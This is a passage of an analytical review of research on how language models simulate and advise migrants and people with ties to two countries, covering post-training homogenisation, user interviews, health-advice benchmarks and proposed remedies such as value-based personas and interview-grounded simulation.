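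Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science*, report a more encouraging result with text. They made simulated Argentines and Bolivians exchange posts, then converted the posts into vectors that represent their meaning. With Llama 4 Maverick, the average post from this mixed group was at a distance of 0.050 from the average post by simulated Peruvians, compared with 0.080 for Argentines alone and 0.071 for Bolivians alone. They conclude that Argentina plus Bolivia is roughly Peru, whose population has both European and Indigenous ancestry.

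I doubt that this shows much about Peru. If M is the midpoint between A and B, its distance from any third point P follows a simple rule:

distance(P, M)² = ½ [distance(P, A)² + distance(P, B)²] − ¼ distance(A, B)²

When a point is about equally far from two others, it is nearly always closer to their midpoint than to either of them. A mixture of Argentines and Bolivians might therefore have moved closer to Mexico or Chile as well as to Peru, and the researchers would need to rule that out. Peruvians are also a national population, so the result is weak evidence about someone with ties to two countries.

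Steering a model by values may suit migrants better than steering it by country. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) builds steering vectors from opposite responses to the same dilemma, without naming a country. In principle, a researcher could use such vectors to shift a simulated migrant's views more on gender equality than on religion, the pattern that the surveys suggest.

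### What post-training removes

Concern about post-training goes back at least to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) summarises that work as finding that models trained on human feedback leaned to the left of the American public and reflected some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over. This finding concerns which opinions models express, not whether post-training also makes simulated people more alike.

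Ziaei tested this by comparing versions of one model from successive stages of training. The first was Llama 3.1 70B after pretraining only, and the later ones were the Tulu 3 models that other researchers built from it. Each version answered six World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from 12 countries, using profiles that included some of those respondents' values. Spread is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones, so a spread of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones.

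| Version | Exact answers correct | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on sample answers | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Training on sample answers cut the overall spread from 1.22 to 0.59 and barely improved accuracy. It also opened a gap between Western countries and the rest, including Nigeria, Bangladesh and China. Other companies' models showed similar gaps, though Qwen 3.5 9B's was small.

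The loss of spread is only partly harmful. Some of the pretrained model's variety was probably noise, because its answers varied more than real people's and its average error was larger than that of the later versions. Each model also gave only its most likely answer for each person. Ziaei estimates that a perfect forecaster with the same profiles would have a spread of only about 0.31. The uneven loss between the two groups of countries is harder to justify, because the pretrained model treated them alike.

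On some moral questions, GPT-4o's answers did not vary at all. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it answered "never" for everyone. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A simulation that leaves this out misrepresents Kenyans, even though few people would want an assistant to defend the Kenyan average.

Other comparisons show weaker or less consistent effects of post-training. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that most models' arguments about values were about as repetitive after post-training as before, or slightly more so. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), post-training made Llama and Qwen more likely to put a person's preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral less likely to do so.

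None of these studies separated migrants from other people. Post-training could help explain why a hundred simulated Turkish German women would give nearly the same answer, but we can't infer from it whether that answer would be closer to Turkish or German opinion.

### Where the developer is based

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared ten Chinese and ten American models with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the World Values Survey. It used 19 questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, and measured similarity in a way that amounts to correlating a model's 19 ratings with a person's. The researchers then fitted a regression:

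similarity = a + b₁ × nationality + b₂ × origin + b₃ × nationality × origin

Models were much less similar to Chinese people than to Americans, even though the Chinese were compared with answers to Chinese prompts. The coefficient for nationality, b₁, was −0.30, with Chinese respondents coded as +½ and Americans as −½. The model's origin was coded the same way, and the coefficient b₃, which captures any tendency to match the developer's own country, was only 0.03. The gap in similarity was therefore about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones.

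Another regression found that similarity rose by 0.042 when the language of the prompt matched the respondent's country, by 0.038 when the persona did, and by 0.008 when the model's origin did. Switching from English to Chinese brings the answers closer to Chinese people and takes them further from Americans, so it narrows the gap between the two by about 0.08. The paper calls the effect slight, which might suggest a smaller change than this, but most of the gap remains.

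These results are evidence against the idea that a model's general values come mainly from its developer's country. They are consistent with companies in both countries using similar data and methods, but don't prove it. The researchers note that about half of web text is in English, that Chinese companies may have trained models on the output of American ones, and that training models to be harmless may favour American moral views. They call these explanations speculative because the companies keep their training data secret.

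The developer's country may matter more on politically sensitive subjects. In the study of border communities, only DeepSeek and Qwen used the language of Chinese state policy when answering questions about identity. A Chinese migrant in the United States might therefore get similar advice about divorce from DeepSeek and GPT, but different accounts of what it means to be Hmong.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

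Nobody seems to have isolated why models fall back on a single country for migrants. Researchers could start with an open model whose training text and intermediate versions are public, and run the two-country test described earlier on each version. If the pretrained model's answers for migrants reflected both countries and the assistant's answers reflected only one, post-training would be the likely cause.

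*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) predicts a model's answers for a combination of identities from the separate effect of each identity, then tests whether the actual answers differ. Researchers could apply the same test to real migrants' answers, to see whether the effects of their two countries interact as they do in the model.

To tell whether the cause is scarce text about a group or text sorted by nation, researchers would need to change what a model learns. They could train one copy of a pretrained model on writing by and about Turkish Germans, and another copy on an equal amount of writing about Turkey and Germany separately. If the first copy then matched real Turkish Germans better but improved for no other group, the original model had probably lacked information about Turkish Germans. If it also improved for Moroccans in the Netherlands, whom the added text never mentioned, it had probably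 learned something more general about how people can belong to two countries.

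## What happens when migrants themselves use these systems?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulated people or from prompts that researchers wrote. In a few studies, researchers have interviewed migrants about the chatbots they use, or watched them use one. None of these studies compares a chatbot's answers with its user's own values, so they leave open whether the daughter in Cologne would get advice that fits her. They do show what migrants ask for, what problems they notice and, in a couple of experiments, how people behave when they have a chatbot available.

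### Getting by in a new country

*Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (Nourian, Callis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 60 students and interviewed 14, most of whom had also taken the survey. International students are first-generation migrants, although many will not stay. The interviewees had lived in the U.S. for about two years on average. Of the 60 students surveyed, 56 had used AI to help them adapt. All 56 used ChatGPT, and most wrote to it only in English.

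The researchers asked the students an open question about their biggest challenges. They then asked those who used AI to tick the kinds of problems they took to a chatbot and rate the help from 1 to 5.

| Kind of problem | Named as a challenge | Used AI for it | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 43% | 86% | 4.27 | 3.88 |
| Paperwork and logistics | 29% | 86% | 4.04 | 3.78 |
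| Social, cultural and language | 75% | 82% | 3.80 | 3.49 |
| Psychological | 39% | 20% | 3.63 | 3.55 |

Nourian and colleagues see a mismatch between the 29 per cent of students who named logistics as a challenge and the 86 per cent who used AI for it. Some of this gap may come from how the questions were asked, since a student who would tick "visa paperwork" on a list might not think of it when asked about the hardest part of moving abroad. The usefulness ratings matter more here. Students found AI significantly less useful for social and cultural problems than for academic ones, though the differences in satisfaction could be due to chance. Only 11 people rated its help with psychological problems.

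Of the 53 students who answered, 45 agreed that AI helped them deal with challenges and stressful situations, and 41 that it helped them adapt. In the interviews, one student was afraid of annoying people by failing to understand them, and valued a chatbot's patience. Another couldn't ask her parents whether some fish was still good because they were asleep in another time zone, so she asked ChatGPT. Families back home also knew little about things like American taxes. Students often had nowhere else to get an answer, which may be why they kept using the chatbot for cultural questions even though they weren't especially satisfied.

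Some students limited what they disclosed. One worried that American immigration authorities or her family in India might get hold of her conversations. Users who hide their background for such reasons are likely to get a model's default answer, even if the model could have adapted its answer to them.

The sample was mostly graduate students with good English, so it offers little evidence about someone like the father in Cologne. Nourian and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lee and colleagues, in which migrants in Finland saw conversational AI as a way to reflect on their identity and stay connected to a culture. That finding is closer to the question of values, but it too concerns how people see the tool rather than how it affects them.

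### Advice that ignores a background or presumes one

For *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues brought together 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic people aged 18 to 24 on the American West Coast in the summer of 2026. Some were international students, but the study didn't select participants by migration background. Participants held two 15-minute conversations with ChatGPT about mental health and wrote reviews of them.

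One Asian international student described burnout tied to her parents' sacrifices and her duty to make them proud, and ChatGPT advised her to prioritise self-care. She felt that this treated a problem rooted in family and culture as an individual one. The daughter in Cologne might feel the same if a chatbot answered her question about her father by telling her to protect her own time. But the student also called ChatGPT "excellent at providing comfort and suggesting next steps".

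ChatGPT also made the opposite mistake with her. She had given her age, gender and country of origin, and it described her as "an immigrant building a life in a new country" and mentioned what many adult children of immigrants struggle with. It had mixed up the first generation with the second, and she felt she belonged to neither. If it had only those three facts, it was guessing, because it couldn't have known whether she had come to study or to settle.

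Other participants noticed assumptions in advice that didn't mention culture. ChatGPT told another Asian international student to open up to a friend, which she said "assumes a culture where mental health is easy to talk about". A woman with several ethnic backgrounds found ChatGPT "too neutral" to be useful on cultural matters. Two Hispanic participants wrote to it in the role of a student whose white friend supported anti-immigration policies. ChatGPT suggested that it was fine to stay quiet. Both disliked the advice, one because she thought people in that position should stand up for themselves.

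These are personal accounts from a very small group, and the workshop may have made cultural failures easier to find. The researchers asked participants to think of what another young person of colour might ask, and used ChatGPT's temporary mode, so it had no memory of earlier conversations. Many people with no migration history would also find "prioritise self-care" a useless answer, and since nobody else did the exercise, we don't know how many of the complaints were specific to these users.

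Advice that matches a user's country of origin can also be unwelcome. One student whom Nourian and colleagues interviewed thought that AI expressed emotions more accurately in Chinese, her native language, but found DeepSeek's replies "condescending, patronizing, mansplaining", which reminded her of how people treated each other at home. I think this complaint matters because a study that compared DeepSeek with opinion in China might have counted the same replies as a success. People who emigrate may be the ones who liked those norms least. A Farsi speaker objected that the chatbot was less intelligent in Farsi than in English.

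*Stereotypically Yours* reports a similar split in interviews about AI companions with a stated race, though the interviews were not about migrants. Some users liked a companion that seemed familiar with experiences like their own. One was pleased that a chatbot playing a Black man did not fit the usual stereotypes.

### Parents and teenagers

Seo, Womack and Ammari (2025) interviewed ten Korean immigrant parents and ten teenagers around New York in the spring of 2025 for *Intergenerational AI Literacy in Korean Immigrant Families*. Most teenagers used AI only in English, and several said its answers in Korean were strange. Most parents used it in Korean and found its Korean awkward. One father, who was fluent in English, still felt "locked out" of a system that hadn't been made for people like him.

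A parent and child in the same home may therefore ask the same chatbot the same question in different languages. As we saw earlier, the language of a prompt can change the advice, so they could come away with different ideas of what a good son or daughter does. Seo and colleagues didn't compare the answers, and their interviews were mostly about schoolwork.

One teenager said she asked ChatGPT when her parents or teachers were "busy or don't get it". The researchers see this as a buffer that reduces friction between the generations. It might also lead to fewer conversations in which parents pass on their views. The study of British Bangladeshis suggested that people learn collectivism partly at home, so over the years this habit could affect how much of it they learn. No one seems to have followed families long enough to find out.

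The researchers found little open conflict over AI in these families. One girl said that her mother's questions about its answers made her think, even when she just wanted to finish. Another had fun checking ChatGPT against Wikipedia with her father. But the families were recruited through churches and Korean language schools and were willing to be interviewed, so they may get along better than most. The study also doesn't separate teenagers born in the United States from those who had moved there.

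### Whose style the writing takes

Two of the teenagers in New York said that they edited AI-generated text until it matched their own style or sounded like them. It is hard for writers to judge for themselves whether such editing is enough. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about culturally grounded topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles, affecting both what they wrote about and how they wrote, and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

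The effect has been measured in national groups, but nobody seems to have run the experiment with migrants or their children. The daughter in Cologne went to school in Germany and may already write like her neighbours, in which case the suggestions would change little. Or a writing assistant might remove the few traces of her family's way of speaking.

### Relying on a chatbot for the news

In *The News Says, the Bot Says*, Zhang, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) observed migrants using a chatbot, though the subject was housing rather than values. They gave four articles about housing to 144 people in Virginia, of whom 48 had grown up there, 48 were immigrants from China and 48 were immigrants from Vietnam. Everyone could question Microsoft's Copilot while reading. Afterwards, with the articles and the chat closed, they retold each story for someone with a similar background.

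The researchers sorted the 1,845 questions by purpose and compared the groups, allowing for age, gender, interest in housing, chatbot experience and total questions asked.

| Type of question | Chinese immigrants, compared with locals | Vietnamese immigrants, compared with locals |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts | −60% | −50% |
| Wider consequences | −75% | −80% |
| Summaries | +103% | +63% |
| Practical guidance | +93% | +145% |
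| Correcting a misunderstanding | +126% | +76% |

The result in the last row is partly due to language. One Vietnamese participant had to clarify that the question was about the United States and not Mỹ Đình, a place in Vietnam. The confusion probably arose because "Mỹ" is also an everyday Vietnamese word for America.

When immigrants' retellings suggested what a reader should do, the suggestions were more likely than those of locals to come from Copilot. The odds were about nine times as high for the Chinese group and 51 times as high for the Vietnamese group. The Vietnamese estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 597, because only 51 Vietnamese and local participants included any suggestions. Both immigrant groups also rated the reading as more valuable than locals did, at about 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.9.

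Zhang and colleagues worry that immigrants who ask fewer analytical questions would be more exposed to misleading news. That may be right, but the immigrants in the study all had limited English, and someone struggling with the text will naturally ask for a summary first. Without a group that read the articles unaided, we can't tell whether Copilot made the immigrants more dependent or gave them practical help they would otherwise have missed. The study bears on values only indirectly. People who get more of their practical advice from a chatbot are also more exposed to whatever norms its answers reflect, but the study covered rents and mortgages, where those norms may hardly matter.

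### A chatbot that speaks for your country

Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, tested how people react when a chatbot presents opinions held in their own country. The 605 participants were 316 Americans and 289 people from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico or Nicaragua. The Latin Americans chatted in Spanish or Portuguese. Nothing suggests that they were migrants, so the results are about national populations, not Latin Americans living in the United States.

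Each participant discussed an issue such as abortion or genetically modified food with a version of Llama, Meta's open model. In the "culturally aligned" condition, the model presented the range of views in the participant's own country. In a second condition, it presented a range of views that was not matched to the participant's country, and in a third it persistently defended one side. Participants answered questions on intercultural empathy before and after the discussion.

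The paper reports that Americans who talked to the non-aligned deliberative chatbot reacted more positively during the chat, and that those positive reactions went with greater empathy (an indirect effect of 0.038, 95 per cent interval 0.003 to 0.073). The title could be read as saying that culturally aligned chatbots made Americans more empathetic, but this result is narrower and concerns the non-aligned version. For Latin Americans the corresponding indirect effect was 0.013, and its interval included zero. The difference between the two effects is 0.025, with a standard error of roughly 0.022 by my calculation, so this result alone doesn't show that the groups differed. The gap was bigger in a similar analysis based on satisfaction with the chatbot, but participants reported both satisfaction and empathy after the chat, so we can't say which led to which.

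The feedback on individual replies is more informative. Latin Americans were more likely than Americans to tag the chatbot as disrespectful, whichever version they got, and to find it culturally unknowledgeable even though it was instructed to represent their country. A Brazilian said it lacked knowledge and that one reply read like an essay for the national school exam. A Colombian wanted more on farmers' incomes and their access to foreign markets, which could be a complaint about shallow answers in general. Language is another possible explanation, since Villanueva and colleagues note that only about 5 per cent of Llama's training data was in languages other than English.

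### Health advice that fits someone else

A wrong guess about someone's favourite breakfast does little harm, but when health advice doesn't fit a patient's norms, the patient may ignore it even if it is sound, or miss a risk. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick up a user's norms from earlier conversations and use them in health advice.

1. The researchers took norms, and the values behind them, from published health profiles of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. For example, one Afghan norm is that a patient may hesitate to ask questions, which rests on respect for authority and on politeness.
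2. They created ten personas per culture and decided at random whether each persona held each value (+1) or not (−1). The average of the values behind a norm determines whether the persona follows it (above zero), avoids it (below zero) or is neutral. An Afghan persona who respects authority but doesn't care about politeness would be neutral about asking questions.
3. GPT-5.2 wrote 18 past conversations for each persona, three of them about health. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept hints such as a greeting or a mention of halal food.
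4. The model being tested read these conversations and answered 52 questions taken from real health forums. GPT-5.2 then checked each answer against a list of what the persona's norms called for.

The second step improves on country labels because two people from one culture, like the daughter and her sister, can want opposite things. The table shows how often GPT-5.2's own advice met the items on the list.

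| What the model received | Norms the persona follows | Norms the persona avoids |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Past conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Past conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| The persona's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% |

Varadarajan and colleagues describe the right-hand column as resistance to stereotypes. I read it differently, because the model scored 47.3 per cent before it knew anything about the user. Its default advice already suits people who don't keep these norms, and the conversations added only about four points. For personas who do keep them, the model failed to meet nearly four fifths of the items even when given a full list of their norms. So missing the hints is only part of the problem. With the conversations, the other four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, met between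 2.6 and 6.2 per cent of the items for norms that personas followed. Results for Afghan personas were poor on both kinds of norm.

The exact rates should be treated with some caution. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-5.2's judgements agreed with those of two human annotators only 64 and 62 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time. The test also assumes that someone who lacks a value wants to avoid the corresponding norm, when they may not care either way. Meeting every item might not be good care, since a patient who hesitates to ask questions could benefit from encouragement to ask them. The personas also have no country of residence, so the test does not distinguish an Afghan who has spent thirty years in Hamburg from one living in Afghanistan.

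*Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs* (Balasuriya Mudiyanselage, Jayprakash and colleagues, 2025) concerns a diaspora, although it tested a model's answers and not its users. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo what health issues a member of each of 21 Asian American groups should worry about, and collected 1,000 answers per group between August and October 2024. On average, 63 per cent of the conditions on a group's list also appeared on the list for "Asian American". This overlap isn't necessarily wrong, because heart disease and diabetes are common almost everywhere.

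The omissions are more serious. The cervical cancer rate among Hmong women in California was 36.6 per 100,000, compared with 11.8 for Asian and Pacific Islander women as a whole and 8.0 for non-Hispanic white women. The model's answers didn't reflect this difference, and they didn't consistently mention the high rates among Vietnamese and Cambodian women. A Hmong woman who relied on such a list could miss a reason to get screened, and the cause would be the broad American category of "Asian and Pacific Islander" rather than a stereotype about one country of origin.

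In other answers, the model seemed to rely on the country of origin. It listed dengue fever, a tropical disease spread by mosquitoes, for Indonesians and Malaysians, which makes sense for someone who visits relatives there but less so for someone who never leaves Ohio. But it also listed refugee trauma for Bhutanese, Burmese and Hmong people, a risk that comes from the history of these diasporas and might be missing from a description of the country alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now a very old model, and newer ones may have much more information about each group, but that information wouldn't show whether the woman asking had ever been a refugee.

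## What improves matters, and should a model adapt to cultural background at all?

Better information about Turkish Germans would help a model simulate a hundred of them. But the daughter in Cologne is one person, and how much a model should consider her background is partly a moral question. Researchers have mostly worked on the technical question of how to give the model something more informative than a country label.

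| Remedy | What the model receives | Test population |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based personas | Statements of what a person believes | National populations of ten countries |
| Subgroup fine-tuning | Training on the most common answers of ethnic, religious and age groups | Groups within Singapore |
| Self-reports | A long interview, earlier survey answers or both | American adults |
| Life histories | Events reported over years of survey interviews | 100 people in the United Kingdom |

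None of these tests set out to measure how well a model represents migrants.

### Values in place of a country label

One option is to give the model a fuller demographic profile. The template in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) includes citizenship, the language spoken at home and whether the person and each parent immigrated, so it would distinguish the daughter from her neighbour with four German grandparents. The model would still have to infer her values from those facts.

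*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* takes a different approach and states the values themselves. The method has four steps.

1. Take a real person's answers to the ten World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map.
2. Have a language model turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", worded so that it implies nothing further. A sentence about opposing homosexuality, for instance, shouldn't suggest that the person is conservative about everything.
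3. Give these sentences to the model under test and record the probability it assigns to each answer to a new question, such as whether divorce is justifiable.
4. Repeat this for many people from the same country and average the probabilities.

The researchers tried this with twelve models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, on 35 questions. For most combinations of model and country, the value-based personas predicted the national average better than a country label did. The largest gains were for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Predictions were worse when the sentences in the second step lacked the cautious wording.

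Adding nationality made a large difference with demographic personas but only a modest one with personas that stated a person's values. This is the most relevant result for migrants, because a value-based persona could state the daughter's own combination of views, and the model wouldn't have to work out which country such a woman belongs to. Most of the improvement came from the first few personas, which is encouraging for groups with small survey samples. But the experiment sampled only national populations, so someone would have to ask migrants the ten questions before building personas for them.

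The simulated answers were still much less varied than real ones. The usual fix is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities, but on a rating scale this also tends to drag the average towards the middle. The researchers therefore added a correction:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

p is the original probability of an answer, r is its number on the scale, and T is the temperature. The researchers choose β so that the average stays the same. The example below uses invented probabilities for a five-point question and a temperature of 2.

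| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 1% | 4% | 10% | 80% | 5% | 3.84 |
| Higher temperature only | 6% | 12% | 18% | 52% | 13% | 3.54 |
| With the correction | 2% | 7% | 15% | 57% | 19% | 3.84 |

The correction brought the spread of answers much closer to that of real populations. However, it spreads out the probabilities without adding any information about the person, so it can restore the right amount of disagreement among a hundred simulated women while misidentifying which of them disagree.

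### When a stated value counts for too much

Predicting a country's average is also easier than predicting a person's answers, since errors about individuals can cancel out. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested how well models predict individuals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each description included the person's country, nine facts such as age and household income, and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. The models then answered 15 other survey questions as that person.

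The models' answers correlated only weakly with the real person's, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression on the same facts reached 0.44, though it had the advantage of being trained on real answers to the same questions. The description explained only 19 per cent of the variation in real people's answers, but about 70 per cent in Gemini's and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. Values accounted for about a third of this explained variation among real people, more than half for Gemini and about seven tenths for GPT-5-mini.

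So if the daughter says that following traditions matters a great deal to her, a model may infer too much about her view of care homes, replacing a stereotype of Turkish people with one of traditional people. Asking again doesn't help much. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for the same people, the variation between runs was only 12 per cent of the human variation that the description left unexplained.

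The persona descriptions didn't mention migration, so a man born in Turkey and living in Germany would have appeared only under "Germany". They also used short labels for each value instead of hedged sentences. Hedging might reduce the problem, but nobody seems to have tested this for individuals.

### Training on a group's answers

Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt, by training it further on examples of the answers researchers want. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* sorted the World Values Survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore by sex, age, ethnicity and religion into 98 overlapping groups. Models then predicted each group's most common answer to 214 questions. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4 per cent of the time without fine-tuning. Seven small open models averaged 45.0 per cent before fine-tuning and 62.4 per cent afterwards, and the best of them, Sailor2-8B,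 rose from 35.6 to 72.0 per cent.

These scores are for groups the models hadn't seen in training, but the groups were new only as combinations. A model might have trained on Buddhists and on Chinese Singaporeans, then been tested on Chinese Buddhists. This limits what the scores can show about migrants, whose particular pair of countries may be missing from any training set. The questions weren't new either, as the training set contained all 214 of them for each of 50 groups. On 49 questions, every group had the same most common answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what Singaporeans in general tend to say. Comparing the trained models with a baseline that always gives the most common national answer would test this.

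The training carried over only weakly to answers in the models' own words. Another model judged how well these answers matched the group's values. The trained models' average success rate against GPT-4.1 rose by 2.2 percentage points, but several of the individual changes were small enough to be due to chance. The benefits were also uneven. Malays aged 55 to 64 began with one of the lowest scores, 39.7 per cent, and gained least among the groups defined by age and ethnicity. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened when measured by how far wrong the answers were.

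A more basic difficulty is that the model is trained on each group's most common answer. If 55 per cent of second-generation Turkish German women agree with a statement, the model learns that they all agree. The researchers acknowledge that this may silence minority views within a group. Many Singaporeans descend from migrants, but the group labels don't record migration, so the study doesn't test how well models represent migrants.

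### Evidence from the person

The remaining remedies rely on what people say about themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

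| Information about the person | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time, so the demographic profile added almost nothing. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time, which is probably about the highest accuracy any method could reach.

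Another of the study's tests shows more directly whether individual evidence can override a stereotype. The researchers compared each simulation with the real person and with a prediction from age, gender, race, ideology and party alone. Simulations based on a short self-description agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Those based on the interview and survey answers agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and relevant evidence for about four in ten more, so the model probably relied less on guesses from the person's group.

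The same could happen with a country assumption. The daughter's account of how her mother wore herself out nursing a grandmother gives a model better evidence about the daughter than her parents' birthplace does. This is an extrapolation, because the study covered Americans interviewed in English and its demographic prediction didn't use country of origin. She wouldn't need to talk for two hours. The interview simulations still scored 67.1 per cent with a random 80 per cent of the transcript removed.

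More information about a person doesn't always help. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises research by Peng and colleagues in which answers based on a survey profile of more than 500 items scored 74.8 per cent across 164 outcomes, and answers based on 14 demographic facts scored 74.6 per cent. The score gives credit for near misses, and random answers got 62.9 per cent, so it would understate a real improvement. The gap was probably also small because the outcomes came from 19 separate studies, and much of the profile had no bearing on them. Personal evidence presumably has to concern the question being asked, so months of chat about films and spreadsheets wouldn't tell an assistant what the daughter thinks about care homes.

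Kinzinger and Hartmann simulated 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. The best of their three open models scored 78.8 per cent, again with credit for near misses. At the greatest level of detail, every model did better with a plain record of a person's earlier answers than with a written portrait based on them. Their published comparisons are of methods, not migrants, but the panel has included households from Turkey from the start, so researchers could use the same design to test families like the one in Cologne.

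Whether the details are the person's own also matters. The invented conversations that Zhong and colleagues used made answers less typical of the group without making most models more accurate. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, found something similar when they gave models life events from a British panel survey. They measured the gap, in either direction, between how much simulated members of a group disagreed with one another and how much real members did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the gap was 0.346 with a fixed profile and 0.252 with their full method, which also trained a small add-on to the model for each person. But random events alone reduced the gap to 0.303, nearly half of the improvement. An instruction to avoid stereotypes barely helped Qwen and made the gap larger for the other two models.

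### One person at home and at work

Even a complete record of someone's past choices may not show what they want now. The daughter might defer to her father at home and contradict her manager at work. An assistant that has stored both facts could infer that she has changed, that one record is wrong, or that she is "moderately deferential", which isn't true of her in either place.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test for cases like this in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*. Of the test's 541 cases, 193 involve preferences that depend on the setting. For example, a user's stored memories might show one taste in restaurants with family and another with clients, and the user asks for a recommendation without saying who is coming. A good reply takes both preferences into account. It can suggest one place for family and another for clients, or ask who is coming.

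The researchers tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had two other models mark each reply out of 20. Even with all the relevant memories in the prompt, the best model averaged less than 15. The models were fairly good at noticing a conflict and describing it accurately. Of the five skills, every model was weakest at asking a useful question.

Simple rules didn't solve the problem. Choosing the preference that appeared in most memories produced a tie in 28 per cent of the cases that depended on setting, and in the rest a single memory often decided the result. Always asking the user was also too crude. The researchers got better results by having the model first choose between six actions: commit to an answer, make it conditional, ask, check a source, wait, or suggest a trial that the user can easily reverse. In all three models tested, replies then matched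 the strength of the evidence better, though Gemini's covered less of the useful content.

Memory systems can also lose the setting before the model sees it. Of four systems that extracted memories from long conversations, the best preserved the whole conflict in 91.7 per cent of cases and the worst in 46.2 per cent. In the daughter's case, a system might store "avoids disagreement" and drop "with her father". The test used invented people and wasn't about culture, but the same error could affect migrants who behave differently with relatives than with colleagues.

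Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that simulations have a deeper version of the problem. They cite personality research in which one person's behaviour varies more between situations than people differ from one another. They say a situation activates an identity, such as parent or employee, along with its norms. They also offer a proof that no fixed persona can reproduce the responses specific to one person. Their alternative stores a set of identities for each person and activates one that suits the situation.

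The contrast seems exaggerated, because that set of identities is also fixed, and an ordinary persona could also state that a woman defers at home and argues at work. Their own tests don't settle the matter either. The new design came closer than fixed personas to how real people's behaviour varies between situations, but none of the systems captured much that was specific to an individual. Still, the argument is a sensible warning against describing someone with a mixed cultural identity by a single average of her two settings.

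### Advice about an ageing father

Suppose the daughter now sends her message about her father's forgetfulness and mentions that her parents came from Turkey. A presumptuous reply would open with how much family duty means in Turkish culture, warn that her father may feel abandoned in a care home, and suggest ways to make room for him in her flat. If she has already visited two care homes, this advice would be useless and perhaps hurtful. A reply that ignored her family and told her to set boundaries would be just as presumptuous.

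A better reply would begin with advice that doesn't depend on culture. Her father should see a doctor, because new forgetfulness at his age can have treatable causes, and a pill dispenser or a daily phone call could make the coming week safer. The reply would then ask whose help her father would accept and how much of the care she wants to take on herself. These questions are worth asking because her answers would change the rest of the advice. Asking "Is family important in your culture?" would hint at the expected answer, and her answer wouldn't change the advice.

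Knowing more about her group would not remove the need to ask her. In our invented example, 55 of 100 second-generation Turkish German women thought adult children should take in an ageing parent, a view held by most people in Turkey but not in Germany. The table shows what happens if a model assumes each woman holds the majority view of some group.

| Group whose majority view the model assumes | Women out of 100 it gets wrong |
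|---|---|
| People in Germany | 55 |
| People in Turkey | 45 |
| Second-generation Turkish German women | 45 |

A model with perfect statistics on these women would do no better than one that confused them with people in Turkey, because the majority view is the same in both groups. Asking each woman one good question could in principle correct all 45 errors. A guess may be good enough when the group is nearly unanimous or the user wants a quick answer about something trivial.

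### What counts as a fair answer?

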